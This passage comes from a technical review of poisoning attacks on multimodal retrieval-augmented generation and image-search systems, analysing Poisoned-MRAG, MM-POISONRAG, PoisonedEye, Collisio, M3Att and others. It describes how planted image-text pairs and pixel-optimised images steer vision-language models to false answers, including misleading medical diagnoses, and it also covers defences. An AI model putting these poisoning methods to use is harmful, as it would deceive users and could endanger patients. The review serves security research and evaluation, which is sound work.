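where $f$ computes the embedding. The first condition asks for more than the attack needs, since a planted pair can reach the model without outranking every genuine one.

### Five planted pairs among 481,782

To meet the second condition, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a description that supports the false answer. They then had GPT-4o answer the question using that description, and revised the text until GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer. They paraphrased the result into five versions and began each with the user's exact question. In one example, the planted texts begin "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" and name Aerovision Industries, a company that doesn't exist, as the developer of a Boeing 707.

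The attack has two versions, which differ in the image the attacker plants. In the dirty-label version, it is the query's own image, placed next to the false text. This version requires no access to the retriever or the model.

In the clean-label version, the planted picture matches the planted text. The attacker uses an image generator to make a picture of what the text describes, then adjusts its pixels until the pair's embedding is close to the query's. This requires the retriever's parameters. It also requires the query image, so this version, like the other, is an exact-image attack.

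Liu and colleagues planted five pairs per query in InfoSeek, a knowledge base of 481,782 pairs, and the system retrieved three pairs for each query. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer to 98% of the queries in the dirty-label version and 94% in the clean-label version. The averages across eight models were 98% and 90% on InfoSeek, and 94% and 86% on OVEN, a second knowledge base with 335,135 pairs.

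The clean-label attacks changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, four times the limit in many training-data attacks. With a limit of 8, the success rate against Claude fell to 74% on InfoSeek and 64% on OVEN.

Each rate comes from only 50 queries, so the gap between 98% and 94% is two queries, and the 95% interval for 49 successes in 50 starts at 89.5%. Liu and colleagues don't say how they chose the queries. Before the attack, the retriever found the right entry for all 50 in both knowledge bases, which suggests they kept queries the system handled well. That probably didn't make retrieval easier for the attacker, because a genuine entry that closely matches the query is hard to displace.

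The choice of false answers may have helped more. For each picture, GPT-4 invented an entity that resembled what the picture showed. Nothing a model learned in training contradicts a description of an imaginary company, but its training may lead it to reject the claim that Airbus built the 707.

### Why the planted pairs almost always come first

A simplified retriever shows how much the attacker gains from a copy of the query image. Suppose it scores each stored pair by adding the similarity $a$ between the two images to the similarity $b$ between the two texts. A planted pair $P$ then outranks a genuine pair $D$ if

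$$\big[a(Q,P)-a(Q,D)\big]+\big[b(Q,P)-b(Q,D)\big]>0.$$

In the dirty-label version, the first bracket can't be negative, because no picture is more similar to the query image than the query image itself. The second bracket is usually positive, because the planted text begins with the user's exact question. Near-perfect retrieval is therefore built into the experiment, and the 98% mainly measures how often the model's answer follows the text it retrieves.

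Liu and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. The table gives their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InfoSeek. "Places filled" is the share of the three retrieved results that were planted pairs.

| Planted picture | Text opens with the question | Places filled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | No | 1% | 2% |
| Generated | Yes | 31% | 28% |
| Generated, then adjusted toward the query | No | 42% | 32% |
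| Generated, then adjusted toward the query | Yes | 97% | 94% |
| The query's own | No | 75% | 76% |
| The query's own | Yes | 100% | 98% |

An attacker who has only a false description and a matching picture almost always fails. Knowing the query's question raises the success rate to 28%, while having the query's picture raises it to 76%. The picture helps more because many different photographs could go with a question like "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" Without any attack, the system's accuracy on 20 test queries fell from 95% to 15% when the retriever searched by the question alone.

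The dirty-label attack's exact copy of the user's picture also seems to help at the generation step. When the system retrieved more pairs than the attacker had planted, so that some genuine pairs also reached the model, the clean-label attack's success rate fell to about 30%, but the dirty-label attack's stayed above 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the genuine pairs when the planted picture looks unlike the user's, as it does in the clean-label attack but not in the dirty-label one.

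The attack is also vulnerable to deduplication, because all five planted pairs contain the same image file. Deleting duplicates left one planted pair per query and cut the success rate from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN. One planted pair was therefore often enough, even with two genuine pairs beside it. The duplicate check compared cryptographic hashes, so it would miss copies that differed by a single pixel.

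### A second photograph of the same aircraft

Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack works when users word the question differently. They had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question and kept the picture unchanged. On InfoSeek, the dirty-label success rate fell from 98% to 95%, and the clean-label rate fell from 94% to 74%. They didn't test whether the attack works when the question stays the same and the user uploads a different photograph of the aircraft.

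The inequality suggests what would happen with a new photograph. The planted picture would no longer have a guaranteed advantage, but the encyclopaedia's picture wouldn't match the query exactly either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new photograph's similarity is 0.7 to the planted picture and 0.8 to the encyclopaedia's, and the question's similarity is 0.9 to the planted text and 0.5 to the article. The planted pair still wins, by 1.6 to 1.3, because its text opens with the question. In the table, however, the wording alone often isn't enough, as pairs with the right question and a generated picture filled only 31% of the places.

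A real photograph of the same aircraft should usually match better than a generated picture of an imaginary one, but worse than an exact copy. On InfoSeek, the planted pairs would then fill between 31% and 100% of the places, which is too wide a range to be of much use to an attacker.

One of the defence tests gives slightly better evidence. Liu and colleagues ran all of OVEN's pictures, including the planted ones, through a program that removes hidden noise and restores the image. The dirty-label success rate fell by only four percentage points. If the program didn't change the user's picture, the planted copies no longer matched it exactly, so the attack probably tolerates small differences. A picture taken from the other side of the aircraft would differ much more.

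### Storing more correct entries

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks, mostly on systems that store only text. They also included *Poisoned-MRAG* and adapted text attacks to systems that store images, and found those systems vulnerable too. They attribute this to the loose connection between stored images and their texts, which lets an attacker keep the image fixed and change only the text. If the fixed image is the query image itself, this is the dirty-label attack and has the same built-in advantage at retrieval.

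Their text experiments show that these attacks succeed much less often when the knowledge base contains more correct texts. For each kind of attack, they drew 500 random questions, removed those to which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer, and kept 100 of the rest. The black-box version of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Its success rate fell to 11% when they added five correct texts per question to the knowledge base, and to 3% when they added 30. With the same additions, the success rate of the most resilient attack fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

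But each added text began with the exact question under attack, which an operator wouldn't know in advance, so the operator had the same unrealistic advantage as the attacker. The equivalent for a system with pictures would be to store several correct entries containing the exact photograph the attacker chose. Correct entries with other photographs of the same aircraft would be easier to collect, but would probably compete less well against the attacker's exact copy.

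Zhang and colleagues also found the attacks less effective in conversations over several turns, where the system rewrites the user's question before it searches. This rewriting makes it less useful for an attacker to know what the user typed.

### When the user sends no picture

Many users type a question without uploading anything. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, consider a text-only query more realistic than one with an image. Their retriever compares the question's text embedding with the embeddings of the stored images. In some tests, a second model then reranks the retrieved images by relevance to the question.

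The query-specific attack plants one image-caption pair per question. In the version that requires no access to the system, GPT-4 writes a false caption and an image generator produces a matching picture. In the stronger version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and adjusts the picture to bring its embedding closer to the question's. In both versions, the attacker needs the question but no query image.

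The attack was tested on 125 of 229 MultiModalQA questions, the ones the models couldn't answer without looking something up. The system gave the attacker's answer to up to 46.4% of them when the attacker had no access, and up to 56.8% when the attacker knew the retriever.

Without an attack, the same system answered only 59.2% of the questions correctly, so the attacker's answer, at 56.8%, appeared almost as often as the right answer had before, though well below the 98% in *Poisoned-MRAG*. On a second collection, WebQA, the planted pair was among the retrieved entries 99.8% of the time, but the attacker's answer scored only 23%. Ha and colleagues explain that the model received two entries in this test, so a genuine one could correct the false one. The scoring may also be strict, since the system scored only 26% without an attack.

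Their other attack aims at all queries at once. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a relevant picture is some distance from the question. The attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(q_i)\big),$$

where $x$ is the planted image, $q_1,\dots,q_d$ are the questions, and $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders. This moves the image toward the middle of the questions, where it can be closer to each of them than any genuine picture is.

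When the attacker had access to the retriever and planted five entries, accuracy on MultiModalQA fell from 59.2% to 8.8%. To make the system reply "sorry" to every query with a single entry, the attacker also needed access to the reranking and answering models. This attack reduced accuracy to 0–0.6% on WebQA and 1.6–23.2% on MultiModalQA.

The sum runs over the questions in the task, apparently the same ones that Ha and colleagues used for testing, so the result isn't good evidence about new questions, although those would probably lie in the same region. The attack is also indiscriminate, and an operator would soon notice that every user was getting an apology as an answer.

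The query-specific entries are harder to find. A filter that compares each picture with its caption caught none of them, because the generated picture shows what the false caption describes. A check for unusual text or altered images caught at most 10.4% of them.

### Image search with a poisoned model

An attacker can also make a search return the wrong pictures by poisoning the search model's training data. In deep hashing, a network turns every image into a short code of $\gamma$ numbers, each $-1$ or $+1$. For two codes $h_1$ and $h_2$, the number of positions in which they differ is

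$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma-\langle h_1,h_2\rangle\big),$$

and the search returns the stored images with the smallest $d$ from the query.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, choose one ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog, and try to make a search with it return pictures of another class, such as violent scenes, while other searches work normally. The attacker leaves the dog photograph unchanged and alters correctly labelled training pictures from the target class, so that training on them also moves the photograph's code toward that class.

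The method extends the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*. Let $G_v$ be the gradient that the dog photograph would produce if it carried the target class's label, and $G_p$ the average gradient of the altered pictures. The attacker minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\langle G_v,G_p\rangle}{\|G_v\|\,\|G_p\|}\right)+\alpha\,\frac{\|G_v-G_p\|}{\|G_v\|\,\|G_p\|}.$$

The first term is the original cosine loss. The second also reduces the difference in size, as in the attack on photographs of cars, and the weight $\alpha$ balances the two. Adding the second term raised the success rate by up to 46 percentage points with one hashing method, but by only about one point in some tests with another.

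Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if more than 30% of the first 40 results belong to the target class. By that measure, the attack succeeded 39% to 90% of the time in the main experiments, which poisoned 0.05% to 0.25% of the training data. Clean models reached the threshold less than 2% of the time. In one test, raising the threshold from 30% to 90% only lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 74.2%, so the low threshold doesn't explain the attack's success.

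In these experiments, the attacker knew the network's design and had copied 10% or 20% of the database by querying it. When the attacker used four other networks as surrogates, the success rate was about 35% on ResNet-34 and 16% to 20% on VGG11.

Average search quality changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points, so the poison didn't damage the model broadly. As with the classifiers, this average doesn't show how the poison affects pictures very close to the target. When Li and colleagues added slight noise to the chosen photograph and recompressed it as a JPEG, the attack still worked about as often. They didn't try a second photograph of the same dog.

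### Where the exact picture could come from

An attacker who poisons a knowledge base has more time than one who poisons training data, because they need the query image only before somebody asks about it, rather than before the victim trains the model. If a photograph goes viral, an attacker could plant false entries about it that day and reach people who ask about it the next day, if the system indexes new pages quickly. Public pictures are therefore a more realistic target for this attack than for an attack on a classifier. The hashing attack doesn't have this advantage, because it requires the victim to train on the poison.

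The dirty-label attack also resembles posting a real photograph with a false story, which people already do. If a system added such a web page to its knowledge base, the page could become a planted pair. The attacker wouldn't need a surrogate model or altered pixels, although guessing the likely question would help.

Liu and colleagues mention promoting a brand, misleading a medical diagnosis and endangering an autonomous car. Promoting a brand could work with a manufacturer's publicity photograph, but is less certain to work with a customer's picture of a car in the street. In the other two cases the picture is normally new, and a medical scan is also private, so an outsider couldn't plant a copy beforehand. These cases call for an attack on a wider range of pictures, such as *PoisonedEye*, which targets a class of queries.

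Li and colleagues describe two ways their chosen photograph could reach the search engine. The attacker could spread it on social media and wait for others to search with it. The attacker could also pose as an ordinary user, run the search and publicise the offensive results to damage the company's reputation. This second method does not depend on anyone else searching with the photograph.

They also suggest that a model's owner could poison their own model so that a few secret photographs bring up an unexpected class. If a suspected copy returns the same results, the owner has evidence of theft. The poison doesn't have to work on any other photograph, because the owner keeps the exact files and submits them.

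## Retrieval systems attacked through a class of queries

Most people who ask about an aircraft upload their own photograph of it. To mislead them, an attacker must plant an entry that the retriever selects for future photographs of the aircraft, and the entry's text must lead the model to the same false answer each time.

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one attack on a single query and another on a whole class of queries. The single-query attack plants only one entry, whereas *Poisoned-MRAG* planted five. In both of the *PoisonedEye* attacks, the entry has to meet the retrieval and answer conditions from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues call their attack highly effective across several query collections, retrievers and vision-language models. For the class-level attack, the strength of this evidence depends on whether the tested queries were held out.

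An attacker who targets a class of queries has fewer false answers to choose from. One planted text can claim that an invented company built every airliner, but it can't give each airliner a different false maker. The question may also vary, so the attacker can no longer rely on opening the text with the user's exact words.

### Why one image can be close to many queries

Suppose a retriever compares only images, and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Scale every embedding to length 1. If $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the embeddings of all photographs in a class and $\mu$ is their average, a planted image with embedding $p$ has an average similarity to the class of

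$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p\cdot q_i \;=\; p\cdot\mu \;\le\; \|\mu\| \;=\; R.$$

The attacker reaches the maximum, $R$, when $p$ points in the same direction as $\mu$, toward the centre of the class. $R$ also measures how compact the class is. It is close to 1 if all the photographs have nearly the same embedding, and close to 0 if their embeddings point in unrelated directions.

In a large class, two randomly chosen photographs have an average similarity of $R^2$. If $R=0.9$, a query's average similarity is 0.9 to the planted image but only 0.81 to an ordinary stored photograph of the class. But the retriever returns only the closest few entries, so the planted image has to be more similar to the query than the best-matching genuine photographs, not just the average one.

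To see when it does, write a query as

$$q = R\,c + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;u,$$

where $c$ is the direction of the centre and $u$ stands for whatever is particular to this photograph, such as its background or the angle of the camera. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A genuine stored photograph has the same form, with its own particulars $u'$. Its similarity to the query is $R^2+(1-R^2)\,u\cdot u'$, so the planted image at the centre beats it if

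$$u\cdot u' < \frac{R}{1+R}.$$

The limit is 0.47 for $R=0.9$ and 0.23 for $R=0.3$. To outrank the planted photograph, a genuine one must therefore share more of what is particular to the query in a compact class than in a spread-out class.

The calculation assumes that all photographs are equally far from the centre and spread around it in all directions. Real classes often consist of separate groups, such as birds in flight and birds on a nest. A query from one group then has many genuine neighbours in that group, while the centre of the whole class may lie between the groups and be close to none of them. An attacker could plant one image per group, but this would require more planted images.

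### How many photographs represent a class

The attacker can't compute the true centre and has to estimate it from $m$ photographs. If the particulars of different photographs are unrelated, a planted image at the estimated centre has an average similarity to a new photograph of about

$$\frac{R^2}{\sqrt{R^2+(1-R^2)/m}}.$$

The table gives this value for two invented classes.

| Photographs the attacker has | Compact class ($R=0.9$) | Spread-out class ($R=0.5$) |
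|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| The whole class | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the attacker knows one photograph, the planted image is no closer to a new query than an ordinary member of the class is. Knowing five photographs gives the attacker about three quarters of the possible gain in the compact class, but under 60% in the spread-out one.

Twenty photographs from one website may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones if they share a background or a photographer. The attacker also has to make a real picture with the desired embedding, usually by adjusting its pixels using the victim's retriever or a similar one. A limit on visible changes may keep the picture's embedding from reaching the centre of the class.

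### One image for many wordings

Experiments with unseen queries are easier to find for systems where the user types a description. Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Poison once, fool many*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the exact query, because people word the same request differently. Their attack, Collisio, plants one image in the database of a search engine whose model the attacker knows. It starts from a set $S$ of wordings and changes an arbitrary picture $x$ to maximise

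$$\sum_{q\in S}\cos\big(f_T(q),\,f_I(\hat{x})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $f_T$ and $f_I$ are the text and image encoders. By the calculation above, this moves the picture toward the centre of the wordings.

The researchers used the test images of Flickr30k and MSCOCO, which have about five captions each. The attacker knew one caption, and the researchers searched with the others. The table gives results for an attacker who did not prepare for different wordings and could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. The CLIP model is the version with a vision transformer as its image encoder, and BLIP-2 is a more accurate search model.

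| Model and collection | Known caption, first place | Other captions, first place | Known caption, top five | Other captions, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 100% | 89.2% | 100% | 95.8% |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 94.5% |
| BLIP-2, Flickr30k | 85.2% | 31.0% | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| BLIP-2, MSCOCO | 67.2% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 48.0% |

On CLIP, an image made for one caption also ranked first for almost nine in ten of the other captions. Knowing the exact words therefore mattered much less than Lazzaro and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that such an attack will probably fail on a reworded query. Their warning is much more accurate for BLIP-2, which they think matches images and texts more tightly, so small changes in wording matter more.

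Preparing for other wordings helped only a little. With 15 variants written by a language model, the first-place rate on Flickr30k rose from 89.2% to 91.0% for CLIP and from 31.0% to 32.0% for BLIP-2. Searching with the known caption and having a model describe the five pictures returned worked better, raising the rate for CLIP to 94.0%, but this requires access to the search engine.

Adding variants did not always help in Lazzaro and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it does. When they used 15 descriptions of only the top picture, the rate on BLIP-2 was 24.3%, compared with 38.6% for a single description. A likely reason is that the extra descriptions mentioned details that the users' captions left out, which moved the centre of the set away from those captions.

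An attacker who doesn't know how the system ranks its results does much worse. When BLIP-2 used a different similarity score from the one the attacker had assumed, the image came first for only 4.7% of the other captions on Flickr30k, though it still reached the top five for 71.8%.

### From wordings to photographs

The method of aiming at an average carries over directly to image queries, with several photographs of an aircraft in place of several captions, but the success rates probably don't. CLIP embeds texts some distance from all genuine pictures, so a planted picture can be closer to a typed query than any of them. When the query is a photograph, the database may contain a genuine picture almost identical to it, and the planted picture has to be even closer.

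The databases were also small, with 1,000 images for Flickr30k and 5,000 for MSCOCO. A database of a million images would usually contain more close matches that could outrank the planted image. Collisio is also closer to an object-level attack than to a class-level one, because five captions of one picture describe a single scene, much as five photographs of one car show a single car.

The planted image sometimes affected searches unrelated to the intended scene. With the larger limit of 8 out of 255, one planted image reduced how often unrelated Flickr30k searches returned the right picture first. The share fell from 61.1% to 58.3% on the same CLIP model and from 57.9% to 53.7% on another, but hardly changed on BLIP-2. This effect is far too small to explain the 89%.

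### From ten questions to every question

Some search engines store documents as screenshots and compare them with typed questions. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on two such retrievers: DSE, which turns each page into one embedding, and ColPali, which uses many per page. The database held about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. The attacker knew the retriever's parameters and planted one page, made from a screenshot that the retriever had ranked near the bottom for the test questions.

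In the easiest test, the attacker targeted ten similar questions at a time and knew all of them. In a harder test, the attacker made the page from about 30,000 training questions on all kinds of subjects, and the researchers tested it on 3,610 new questions from the same source.

| Questions | Where the planted page appeared | DSE | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known, similar questions | First place | 100% | 100% |
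| New questions on any subject | First place | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| New questions on any subject | Top ten | 41.9% | 26.4% |
| New questions on any subject | Top 100 | 70.0% | 52.0% |

The rate falls from 100% for known questions to 11.8% and 10.3% for new ones, and all three figures count only first-place rankings. Still, it is remarkable that one page can rank first among more than a million for one in nine questions on unrelated subjects.

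Neither test is quite a class-level attack, because the attacker had used all the known questions, which were on one topic, to make the page, and the new questions covered everything a user might ask. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants a phone to appear first when people look for a cheap smartphone. Testing that case would require making a page from some questions about cheap phones and trying it on others. The rate would probably lie between those in the table, because new questions on one topic should be closer to the known ones than questions on any subject are.

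The wider target also required more visible changes. For ten known questions, the attacker could reach the top five every time while adjusting only 0.5% to 1% of the pixels at each step. With changes that small, none of the methods worked well on new questions. The rates in the table come from attacks without this limit, which visibly damaged the page. The damage may not matter to someone who only wants to ruin the search results, but it matters to a seller who needs customers to read the page.

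Success also depended heavily on the kind of document. Zhuang and colleagues planted the page made from Wikipedia questions in ten other collections. On DSE, it reached the top five for 69.2% of the questions in one collection and 0.06% in another. When they sorted the training questions into 100 clusters and planted one page per cluster, the rates on DSE ranged from 2.8% to 89.4%. In a French collection, one of the hardest, 100 pages reached the top five for 7% of the questions on DSE and 1% on ColPali.

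These tests cover only retrieval. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) also covers the answer a vision-language model writes from the retrieved pages. The attacker again plants a single image, either to spread a false claim in response to one query or a group of queries, or to make the system useless for all queries. Both attacks worked when the attacker had access to the models. Without that access, the attacker used generative models to produce the page, and the systems tested resisted the attack aimed at all queries.

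Relevance alone can make a page rank highly for questions about its topic, and an attacker can write such a page without access to the retriever. No ordinary page is relevant to every question, so an attack on all queries probably requires fitting the page's pixels to the specific retriever. If so, a group of related queries is a more practical target than all queries for an attacker without that access.

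### Medical images that look alike

In a medical system, a doctor might upload a new chest X-ray, and the retriever would look for similar X-rays stored with their reports. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on such systems, called M3Att, in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacker knows none of the queries but has a sample of images resembling the knowledge base. The researchers suggest the attacker could collect this sample by using the system and keeping what it retrieves.

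Chest X-rays of different people look much alike, so their embeddings lie close together. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes attacks on a specific query ineffective when the attacker has guessed the query wrongly, because many genuine X-rays are as close to the actual query as the poison is. This agrees with the calculation above, where a copy of one class member has no advantage when the query is another member. An exact copy of the right X-ray would still be retrieved first.

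The experiments don't test this argument directly. They compare M3Att only with LIAR, an attack on text systems that was adapted to images for the comparison and also runs without access to the queries. They show that M3Att usually does more damage than LIAR, but not how much worse an attack on a wrongly guessed X-ray would do.

M3Att exploits the same crowding. It divides the sample into 40 clusters and estimates the centre of each from the 50 images closest to it. For each cluster, it takes a similar image and adjusts the pixel values by up to 16 out of 255 to bring the image closer to that centre. The attacker then attaches a report with a misleading but plausible diagnosis. The 40 planted image-report pairs make up less than 1% of the knowledge base.

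The test queries came from a held-out part of each dataset. In one example, the adjustment raised the share of queries that returned a planted image in the top five from about 0.01% to about 5%. An average cluster holds 2.5% of the images, so the planted image reached about two clusters' worth of queries. On one chest X-ray collection with a CLIP retriever, one of the planted images came first for 32.6% of queries, and at least one reached the top five for 75.9%.

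The effect on the final answers was much less consistent. In these tests the model received only the top entry, and the researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing would score 0%. With the SigLIP retriever, GPT-4o's score on one set of tissue images fell from 74.4% to 55.5%. GPT-5's score on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays fell only from 91.8% to 91.0%. The scores count all wrong answers alike, so they don't show how often an attacker could obtain one particular false diagnosis. In this respect M3Att is closer to indiscriminate poisoning of a medical system than to a targeted attack on a class such as all X-rays with a fracture.

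Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't see the retriever's parameters, and this attacker did nearly as well. But the attacker still had to measure how close each trial image was to the centre, over hundreds of rounds of adjustment, and a hospital's system is unlikely to reveal such scores to an outsider. An attacker who knew that the hospital used a public retriever could compute the scores without access to the hospital's system, but would then have the parameters too.

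The paper reports that simple filters left the attack largely unchanged, which is true of six of the seven tested on the chest X-rays. The seventh, which checked whether each image matched its report, lowered the top-five rate substantially, from 75.9% to 57.9%, though the attack still reached more than half of the queries.

An operator could also look for entries that the system retrieves unusually often. Since 40 planted pairs are less than 1% of the knowledge base, it has more than 4,000 entries, and the average entry can reach the top five for no more than about 0.13% of queries. An image that reaches the top five for 5% of queries is retrieved about 40 times as often. This check would raise false alarms because some genuine images are also retrieved often, but an attacker can't easily avoid it because the attack depends on one entry being retrieved for many queries.

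### Whether the model accepts the planted picture

*Vis-Poison* (2026) measures both steps together, using planted pictures that carry the false information themselves, without relying on a false text. It reports success rates of 40% to 65% for the complete attack on two knowledge bases of 30,000 entries. The answering models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, so newer models are still vulnerable to such attacks.

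The choice of model made little difference. In one of the two pipelines on the COCO knowledge base, the lowest rates for the five models were all between 40.2% and 42.9%. The rates would probably vary more across models from five different developers if most outcomes depended on the model, so the retrieval step may be what limits the attack.

The planted pictures had more influence on questions that the models couldn't answer reliably from their own knowledge, but even on easy questions they led to the attacker's answer 63.3% of the time on average. This matters for a class-level attack because a class usually contains both familiar and obscure things. A model may accept a false maker for a Boeing 707 even when it knows the real one, and it is more likely to accept one for an aircraft it hardly knows.

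The 40% to 65% rate is about as high as the best that Ha and colleagues reached with known questions. It would be strong evidence for a class-level attack only if the attacker had made the planted pictures without using the tested queries.
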